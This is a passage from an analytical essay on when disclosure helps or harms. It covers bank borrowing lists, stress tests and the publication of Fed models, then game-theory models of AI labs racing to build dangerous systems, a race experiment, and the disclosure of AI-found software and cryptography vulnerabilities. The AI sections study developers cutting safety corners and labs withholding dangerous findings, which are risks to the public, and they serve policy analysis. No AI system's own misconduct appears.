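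The lists therefore clearly harmed the banks named on them, but the withdrawals could have been a run, a reasonable response to bad news, or some of each. To tell these apart, we would need to observe depositors who already knew about the loans and withdrew only when everyone else found out, just as the Argentine banks already had their information and pulled back only when it became public.

An earlier version, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), also found that once the Clerk named more banks, the stigma faded for those named first. This fits the idea that depositors were using the lists to judge banks, since being listed is weaker evidence about a bank when many others are listed too. It also fits a panic that shifted to the newly named banks. Anbil left this finding out of the published abstract, so it probably deserves less weight than the main one.

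A comparison between listed and unlisted banks also can't show how much the banking system lost. If depositors moved their money from listed banks to unlisted ones, total deposits didn't change. If they took cash home, banks had less money to lend. And if the lists made people nervous about every bank, deposits may have fallen at unlisted banks too, and the comparison would understate the damage.

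Events a few months later suggest that such transfers can be large without doing much harm to the economy. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country and had officials reopen the sound ones in stages, so a bank's reopening date became a public signal of its health. Jaremski and Richardson found that banks that reopened quickly received more deposits than those that reopened only a few weeks later, and the late banks suffered from the stigma for the rest of the decade. Yet places whose banks reopened late, on average, recovered about as fast as other places. This is some reassurance about disclosure, but officials had just approved the banks that reopened in 1933, unlike those on the 1932 lists.

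Anbil concludes that a lender of last resort would reduce stigma by never revealing who borrows from it. Secrecy matters even if depositors respond sensibly to news that a bank has borrowed, because a bank that expects exposure may delay borrowing until it is too late. But banks would have to trust the promise of secrecy, and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's first borrowers had also expected their loans to stay confidential.

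### Depositors at transparent banks

Runs are rare, so economists also study how deposits respond to ordinary news. In *Bank transparency and deposit flows*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) studied US commercial banks from 1994 to 2019 and found that uninsured deposits, which depositors can lose if the bank fails, respond more strongly to a bank's performance when the bank is more transparent. The effects could be large, because depositors provide about 70% of banks' funding (Knowledge at Wharton, *How transparency at banks changes deposit flows*).

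A depositor who ignored what other depositors do would still react more to more precise figures, because she should give them more weight in her own estimate of the bank's health. A stronger reaction therefore does not by itself show that transparency makes banks more fragile.

Depositors' reactions can also be useful, because money that moves from badly run banks to well-run ones gives managers a reason to be careful. A transparent bank with good results should gain deposits more easily than an opaque one. To show harm through coordination, a study would have to find that the same news drives out more money when each withdrawal hurts the people who stay. Hertzberg and colleagues cite such a result for mutual funds. Investors have more reason to get out before others do when a fund's assets are hard to sell, and Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang found that they react more to poor past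 performance in those funds. That is evidence of complementarity among investors, but it doesn't show that clearer accounts would make the problem worse.

### The stress tests of 2009

The best-known case for disclosure is the first US stress test, in which supervisors estimated how the largest banks would cope with a deeper recession and published the results for each bank. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gives the usual view in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr 2025) that the test restored confidence in the banks, enabled them to raise new capital and got credit flowing again.

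This may be right, but it's hard to tell how much of the recovery came from publication. Supervisors tested the largest banks together, so there was no similar group with secret results to compare them with. The Treasury had also promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough from investors, so lenders who read that a bank was short of capital also knew that the shortfall would be covered. As with the rescue package for the Mexican peso, the fundamentals changed at the same time as the announcement.

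The 2009 episode shows at least that a government can publish bad news about particular banks during a panic without starting a run. Depositors who saw the 1932 lists had reason to worry but could not tell how weak each bank was or whether more help would follow. In 2009, investors learned how large each bank's shortfall was and how the bank would fill it. This may explain the different outcomes, but so may federal deposit insurance, which covered most depositors in 2009 and did not exist in 1932.

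### Should banks see the examiner's models?

The Federal Reserve now runs a stress test every year and uses the results to decide how much capital each large bank must hold. Lenders can also learn about the banks from the published results. The recent dispute is about publishing the models that produce the results, since banks could learn from them how the Fed will judge them.

Bank lobby groups sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more say over its stress tests. In October 2025 the Fed proposed opening its models and scenarios to public comment, and released the details of the models with the proposal. It then decided to leave capital requirements unchanged while it considered the comments. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this would freeze the requirements at outdated levels. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace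 stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the projected capital losses in the June 2026 results were the smallest since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved the reform by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Fed will invite comments on its scenarios and models every year, and will base each bank's capital requirement on the average of the bank's last two stress test results. 鲍 adds in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

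Averaging each bank's results over two years could achieve that reduction without any disclosure, so the case for publishing the models depends on other benefits. If a bank's results are 3, 5 and 4 in successive years, its requirement would normally rise by 2 and then fall by 1. With averaging, it moves only from 4 to 4.5. The change in a two-year average is half the difference between the latest result and the one from two years earlier. If results in different years are unrelated, a typical change is therefore half as large as it would be without averaging.

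Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that the reform will give the public more assurance that the tests reflect the risks banks take. The lobby groups say that outside comments will make the models more accurate and let banks plan their capital more prudently. One of them, the Bank Policy Institute, also told Banking Dive that Barr's alternative would conflict with the law and with commitments the Fed had made to a federal court. Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected to the averaging plan because it would give banks more certainty, which she called "the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

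Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, made the fullest case against disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expects banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to put on temporary hedges that look good in the test but that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He also expects them to complain about models that are too strict but not about those that are too lenient, so that each round of comments lowers requirements a little. He thinks the annual review will make the Fed slower to update its models when banks invent new products.

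Most of these problems have nothing to do with coordination. A single bank facing a single examiner would have the same reasons to exploit a weak model and lobby against a strict one. Neither side in this dispute has emphasized the risk that publishing the models would start a run.

One of Barr's objections does resemble the theory of public information. He fears a "model monoculture", in which banks spend less on their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models instead. This is like the bus firm that cancels its market research when the ministry publishes a forecast. Suppose ten banks each have their own model of the losses on some type of loan, and each model is typically wrong by 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates is typically wrong by only about 1.6 points, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If all ten banks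 use the Fed's model, and it is no more accurate than theirs, they share one error, typically of 5 points. They may then all buy too many of the same loans, even if no bank cares what the others do.

How serious this is depends on how good the Fed's models are and how much independent work banks give up, and nobody has measured either. Barr notes that the Fed accepts in its proposal that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate how much this will affect capital. He adds that before publishing the models, the Fed could have asked whether it should, since it can't take the details back. That criticism seems fair whatever the benefits of disclosure turn out to be.

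Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, proposes no longer using the test to set capital requirements. Supervisors would instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would avoid much of the problem because banks would gain less from learning the models, though they would presumably still want to do well in a test that supervisors took seriously.

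Banks' investments may eventually provide some evidence of gaming, such as a shift towards loans on which the published models predict smaller losses than the banks' internal models do. But the Fed proposed to change the models as well as publish them, so it will be hard to separate the effects of publication from those of the changes. According to Barr, the changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion if the Fed had used them in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expects changes to a fourth model, which predicts banks' revenue, to offset most of this, but Barr doubts that the offset will last.

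## What rivals racing to build a dangerous technology learn about each other

Developers racing to build a dangerous technology want to know how capable their rivals are and whether those rivals are holding back. Transparency in such a race means how well rivals can see each other's capabilities or actions. These races often involve complementarity, because a developer whose rival cuts corners on safety has more reason to do the same. An accident could harm both of them and everyone else.

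### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked whether teams racing to build the first powerful AI would be safer if they knew more about each other. In their model, which a journal published in 2016, each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1. The winner is the team with the highest score:

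score = capability − safety

The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − enmity if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care whose AI succeeds, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1 and 0.7, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety of 0.3, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.7. The laggard could reach that score only by giving up safety altogether, but its AI would be certain to cause a disaster, so it gains nothing by trying to win. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could overtake it. The leader wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 70%. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided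 by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + enmity, again capped at 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risk to improve their chances. If neither team knows even its own capability, both see an even chance of winning and choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

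The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the upper limit shown.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
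| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a developer that can test its own models can't remain ignorant of its own capability. When teams know their own capability, also learning their rivals' usually increases the risk, though it reduces the risk in the fourth row, where enmity is moderate and capabilities don't vary much.

When teams know only their own capability, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. When they also know each other's capability, two strong teams can be just as dangerous as two weak ones if they are close in capability. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

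The number of teams matters for the same reason. In the last row, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0% if teams know only their own capability, because the best of five is less likely to be weak. If teams also know each other's capability, the risk rises from 12% to 27%, because the top two of five are more likely to be close in capability.

### When a small lead decides the race

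In that model the higher score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same choices and payoffs for two competing states and make the result uncertain:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

A state's lead is its score minus its rival's, and decisiveness measures how likely a state with a small lead is to win. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, decisiveness is infinite.

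Consider two states that know they are evenly matched. If one gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by a quarter of that amount times decisiveness. Winning instead of losing is worth enmity times safety, since an equally careful rival would otherwise have won. Against this, the state has an even chance of winning anyway and would then bear the extra risk. The gain and the cost balance when

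safety = 2 / (decisiveness × enmity)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With enmity of 0.9, evenly matched states are completely safe when decisiveness is 2, but choose a safety of only 0.22 when it is 10. The next table gives the chance of disaster implied by the model when two states know both capabilities and enmity is 0.9.

| Gap in capability | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 4 | Decisiveness 10 |
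|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 32% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore lower or raise the risk. States relax if they discover a wide gap, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, but they cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. When decisiveness is 10, the risk differs by 69 percentage points between the two cases. When decisiveness is 2, neither discovery matters much, and the small remaining risk comes from a trailing state that cuts corners and wins by luck.

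Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once decisiveness exceeds 6. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are evenly matched start taking fewer risks especially quickly, because a small change in safety affects the odds of winning most when the race is close. A state that knows only its own capability has to allow for many possible gaps between itself and its rivals, so it adjusts more slowly.

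In the plotted case, however, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply that the risks with public and private capabilities both approach just under 50% as decisiveness grows without limit, so the difference between them disappears again. The difference persists if capabilities vary more. With an upper limit of 4 on capability, the risk approaches 21% when capabilities are public and 8% when they are private.

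These results also depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states then take less care, whatever they know about each other.

### Bombs, missiles and satellites

The race for the atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began to hide their work, and the government spent more on speed relative to safety. The government was also uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. This suggests that better information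 about a distant rival could have slowed the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the opposite effect is the launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, which revealed that the rivals were close in space technology and prompted the United States to speed up its own satellite programme.

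These cases are weak evidence for the model. Both involve the same two countries and Soviet announcements made in the same month, and the United States sped up both times, so it is hard to separate its reaction to the missiles from its reaction to the satellite. Danger in the missile case is also measured by the number of weapons built, whereas the model is about cutting corners on safety. The missile case does support the narrower point that boasts nobody can check may provoke a rival rather than discourage it.

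### Stopping where a rival can see it

According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms could stop without an agreement if they could watch each other.

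Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The risk of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. Once its rival has stopped, the firm continues as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the risk of losing them. It therefore stops when the risk reaches 0.5 a year, after about 2.3 years.

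If both firms are still racing at that point, either can stop without being left behind, because the other will see this and stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never race past this point in equilibrium when they see each other's decisions immediately. In this example, both firms stop exactly there. They would not stop earlier, because if one did, the other would have a reason to continue.

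Even with perfect transparency, there is a 53% chance that the disaster has already happened by the time the firms stop. If they could sign an enforceable agreement to stop together, they would weigh the risk against their joint gain of only 0.25 a year and stop after less than seven months, with a 12% chance of disaster. That agreement would still reflect only the firms' interests, because the model leaves out harm to anyone else.

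Suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls further behind and still faces the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which profits respond to technology as before, disaster arrives at a constant rate of 1 a year, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival never stops is worth 0.74. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

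Few developers could hide a complete halt for 15 years, so delay alone is not much of a threat in this example. Shorter delays do less damage. Each firm would like the other to stop first, but the firm that holds out gains only the extra profit it can make before the news arrives. Once news is fast enough, firms overshoot the stopping point by an average time roughly proportional to the delay.

### Trusting a rival to stop

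A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, though one that thought the danger was negligible would behave in the same way. They find three zones of trust when the risk is already high enough that firms would like to stop together:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With intermediate trust, firms may stop at once or race forever, and both are equilibria.
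- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and two firms that are both willing to stop become less likely to race forever as trust rises.

Faster news can move firms from the intermediate zone to the low one. The table shows what each course of action is worth in the same example, measured in years of current profit. It assumes that each firm puts the odds that its rival is willing to stop at 0.09, or a chance of about 8%.

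| Average delay before a firm sees its rival stop | Stop on an agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The columns for the agreed date and for waiting assume that a willing rival keeps to the date. The column for stopping first assumes that the willing rival races until it sees the other firm stop.

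With a four-year delay, a firm does best to stop on the agreed date. If it kept racing until it had proof that its rival had stopped, it would risk disaster for years. Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither firm would stop first.

With a one-year delay, proof that a rival has stopped comes soon enough that each firm would rather let the date pass and wait for it, so neither stops. Stopping first is still worse for a firm than racing, because its rival would take too long to notice and may not be willing to stop at all. Although the firms learn about each other four times as fast, every equilibrium now ends in disaster.

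With a six-month delay, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever. One firm can then stop without waiting for the other, and a willing rival will follow when it sees this. In this example, early stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about seven months and about 2.3 years, but possible when the delay is shorter or longer.

Restraint is more fragile when it returns at a seven-month delay than it was before it disappeared at 2.3 years. Fudenberg and Koh's theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that two firms willing to hold back still race forever, but here that bound is 90% with a six-month delay and 30% even with instant news. With instant news, the firms can be sure of avoiding the race only if one leads and the other follows, so it would help to agree in advance which goes first.

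Firms in the example need very little trust in each other to stop racing. If news is instant, a firm will stop first even if it sees only a 5% chance that its rival is willing to follow, because racing is worth so little when the risk is 1 a year. If the risk were 0.55 a year, the firm would need to see a 16% chance. The example shows how faster news can backfire, but not how much trust real developers would need.

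### Progress inside the laboratory

Firms rarely decide to stop for good. In September 2026, Amodei called instead for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. Firms can race at full speed or slow down enough to stay level with safety research.

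Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, profits respond to technology as in the earlier examples, and the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If the risk is below 0.125 a year, firms earn more by racing than by pacing themselves together, so they race. If it is above 0.25, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms would be better off pacing.

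Pacing in this middle range is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model produces profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot undo the lead.

With a risk of 0.2 a year and a discount rate of 30%, pacing is worth 5.71 years of current profit to each firm. Racing in secret is worth

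8 − 4 × exp(−lag / 8)

where the lag is the number of years between developing a model and deploying it. This is only 4 if there is no lag, but it passes 5.71 when the lag reaches about 4.5 years. At lower risks, firms have less to lose from a race, so the longest lag that still allows pacing is much shorter. It is about 14 months if the risk is 0.15 a year, and less than three months if it is 0.13.

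Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The case for this is strongest when the risk is between 0.125 and 0.25, because below that range pacing fails even with no lag, and at 0.25 or above it can survive any lag. Even within the range, an evaluator cannot make firms choose pacing, because racing remains an equilibrium, just as nobody investing remained an equilibrium in the bus case.

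### Why the models disagree

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, danger is greatest when the rivals are evenly matched, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a leader may pause to let its rival catch up so that they can pace themselves together. The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Model | What rivals learn | Can they respond? | What a lead brings | Effect of learning more |
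|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's capabilities | Only in their one choice of safety | Certain victory | Usually more dangerous |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each other's capabilities | Only in their one choice of safety | Better odds of victory | More dangerous only when decisiveness is high |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Yes, by stopping | Higher profits | Usually safer, but can backfire when trust is limited |
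| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How far a rival has advanced | Yes, by changing speed | Higher profits | Makes pacing easier |

When rivals choose how safe to be only once and at the same time, neither can reward the other for being careful. Learning the other's capability then only helps a rival judge how much it could gain by cutting corners. If rivals can instead watch each other and react, one can slow down expecting the other to do the same, and one that secretly speeds up has to expect a response once the other finds out.

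It also matters whether the first developer to reach some level of AI would gain a permanent advantage. If so, a short secret sprint near the end could be worth a great deal, and rivals would respond too late. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't gain such an advantage. A small lead brings them slightly higher profits only while it lasts, so they have less reason to risk a race for it. People who expect AI to produce a sudden, decisive advantage should therefore give more weight to Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about revealing that rivals are close.

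In practice, it may be hard to reveal a rival's conduct without revealing its capability. Confirming that a company had paused would probably also reveal how advanced its best model was, and a safety report warning of a dangerous ability could reveal this too. Firms might then trust each other more but also discover that their capabilities were nearly equal. It would be safer for inspectors to report only whether each company had kept to an agreed limit, much as a bank supervisor can announce that a bank has passed an inspection without publishing its accounts.

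### An experiment with visible rivals

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can watch a rival. Pairs of online participants played companies in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

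The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

It was hard for both participants to keep choosing safely under these rules. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two participants who always chose safely would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice while the other stayed safe, that participant would win and expect about 99 points, after allowing for a 10% chance of a setback. As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisive races, giving up a little safety could win a close race.

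The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. They chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

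The best predictor of whether a participant would choose unsafe development was the rival's choice in the previous round. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the assumption that rivals react to each other's conduct, and it means that people also tended to respond to safe choices by choosing safely.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a simple regression, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. In a more detailed regression, participants who were behind were more likely to choose it when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis also accounted for participants' first choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after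 their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results do not show that one round's choice causes the next.

Every participant in the experiment could see the rival's previous choice, position and accumulated risk, so there was no group with hidden moves for comparison. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the models hurts both sides. A test of Fudenberg and Koh's argument would need a shared disaster, a way to stop the race, and news of a rival's choices that reached some pairs immediately and others only after several rounds.

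## Warnings and safety reports about advanced AI systems

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its AI model can publish a warning so that others can protect themselves. Its rivals will also read the warning, and may conclude that the developer is ahead of them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish such a warning and a rival that may speed up in response.

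### Who warns and who stays silent

In Ding's numerical example, a lab's tests have a 20% chance of producing evidence of danger that outsiders can check. A lab that has found such evidence has a 70% chance of being advanced, compared with 10% for a lab that hasn't. An advanced lab has reached a milestone that its rival could still match by hurrying. The lab can stay silent or publish its evidence so that defenders can patch software or tighten access. A warning proves the danger but contains no direct information about the lab's progress.

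The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next research effort, which Ding calls pursuit. The rival gains 10 from pursuit if the lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way it loses 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident. After a warning, pursuit is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 60%. With no news, it isn't worthwhile.

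If every lab with a dangerous finding published it, 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs and the rival would always pursue. Pursuit lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 3, because it has a lead to lose, and any other lab's payoff by 1. Advanced labs therefore have more reason to stay silent.

Suppose a warning is worth 4 to a lab, and preparing one costs anything from 0 to 12 with equal probability. If the rival always pursued, advanced labs would warn only when their cost was below 1, and other labs when theirs was below 3. Advanced labs would then send only 44% of warnings, so pursuit wouldn't be worthwhile. If the rival never pursued, all labs would warn when their cost was below 4, advanced labs' share would return to 70%, and pursuit would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival pursues after 60.6% of warnings. This deters just enough advanced labs to bring their share of warnings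 down to 60%, which leaves the rival indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

At that rate of pursuit, a lab with a cost of 3 publishes its evidence only if it isn't advanced, although the danger is the same either way. Advanced labs report 18% of their dangerous findings, and other labs report 28%.

### Rewards for reporting

In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while pursuit raises the chance by 4 points. Without warnings, the chance would be 3.6%. An accident would also hurt a lab, so a warning's protection is worth 0.75 to the lab. Any value above 0.75 in the table includes an outside reward, such as a subsidy, that makes up the difference.

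| What a lab can do | Value of a warning to the lab | Public warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn publicly, no reward | 0.75 | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| Warn publicly, best reward | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| Warn publicly, larger reward | 4 | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| Warn publicly, very large reward | 7 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Warn publicly or in confidence, larger reward | 4 in public, 3.75 in confidence | 8.3% | −0.159 |

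When the reward for warning is larger, more labs warn, including advanced ones. This gives the rival more reason to pursue, so it pursues more often until enough advanced labs stop warning again. With a reward of 4, each warning still lowers the risk by about 0.6 points after accounting for pursuit. With a reward of 7, the rival always pursues, so each warning raises the risk by 1 point, and labs issue more warnings.

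An official who looked only at published warnings could miss this, because the evidence in them would still be sound and the share from advanced labs would stay at 60% until pursuit became certain. The share is constant only because Ding's example has one rival with known costs. If rivals have different costs of speeding up, the share rises slightly with the reward, though pursuit still becomes more frequent.

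A lab that gets no reward for warning will warn only to avoid an accident that would also hurt it. It does so when the protection defenders would provide outweighs the combined effect of the extra danger from pursuit, the loss of its lead and the cost of preparing the warning. Ding proves that unrewarded warnings therefore always lower the risk of an accident in this model, even though some trigger pursuit.

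This argument fails if the lab's interests differ too much from everyone else's. A warning might mainly protect the lab's own customers, while the pursuit it provokes endangers people the lab ignores. A lab may also publish a frightening announcement because it expects the publicity to attract customers, even when the resulting pursuit will do more damage than the defenders can prevent.

When a warning is worth 1 or less to a lab, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof that the lab was advanced. Ding rules this out with a standard argument. Labs that aren't advanced would gain most easily from warning, since pursuit hurts them less, so the rival should conclude that an unexpected warning comes from one of them. This argument requires more reasoning from the rival than most people managed in the beauty-contest experiments.

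### A confidential channel

Now suppose labs can also report to some defenders without the rival finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it cuts the risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. An advanced lab loses only 0.25 by choosing it. If the rival pursued after more than 8.3% of public warnings, every advanced lab would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from labs without a lead, and the rival would stop pursuing. The rival therefore ends up pursuing after 8.3% of public warnings.

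About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel. The others still warn in public. Because pursuit is now rare, more labs of both kinds report what they find. Risk falls more than six times as much as it does with public warnings alone.

In a less favourable equilibrium, all labs report confidentially and nobody warns the public. Ding's formulas imply that the risk would then fall by 0.125 points, still about five times the fall from public warnings alone at this reward. These comparisons assume that confidential reports never leak.

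All the figures come from illustrative numbers that Ding chose, so they show how the effects could work but don't estimate their size. The direction of the results also depends on the rival being able to catch up. If the lab's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would have less reason to hide.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It did not release the model to the general public, and started a programme called Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. Anthropic told the software's developers about unpatched vulnerabilities, and the details were to stay private until the developers had had time to fix them. The public learned that the danger existed and how the model had scored on various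 tests.

Anthropic published much of its progress, so rivals didn't have to infer it from the warning, as rivals in the model do. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview.

Altman had a competitive interest in saying so. But if he was even partly right, Ding's reassuring result about unrewarded warnings doesn't apply to the Mythos announcement, because good publicity would have been part of Anthropic's reward. However, Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, which a company interested only in marketing would have been less willing to do. Outsiders can't tell how large the reward was without knowing how Anthropic weighed the publicity against the lost sales.

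The expansion of OpenAI's programme is weak evidence of pursuit, because the programme had existed since February and giving more defenders access is different from building stronger models faster. Ding says it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did after 7 April with its earlier plans for computing power and releases.

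Five months later, OpenAI took a similar approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI might have built the model just as quickly if Anthropic had said nothing in April.

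Better evidence that labs react to news of each other's progress comes from a case that involved no safety warning. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding cites this as an example of a competitor responding to signs of progress. A confirmed danger might have made OpenAI more cautious, so the case supports only the part of the model in which good news about a rival encourages pursuit.

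### Weaknesses in cryptography

In the second case, the public learned much less. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

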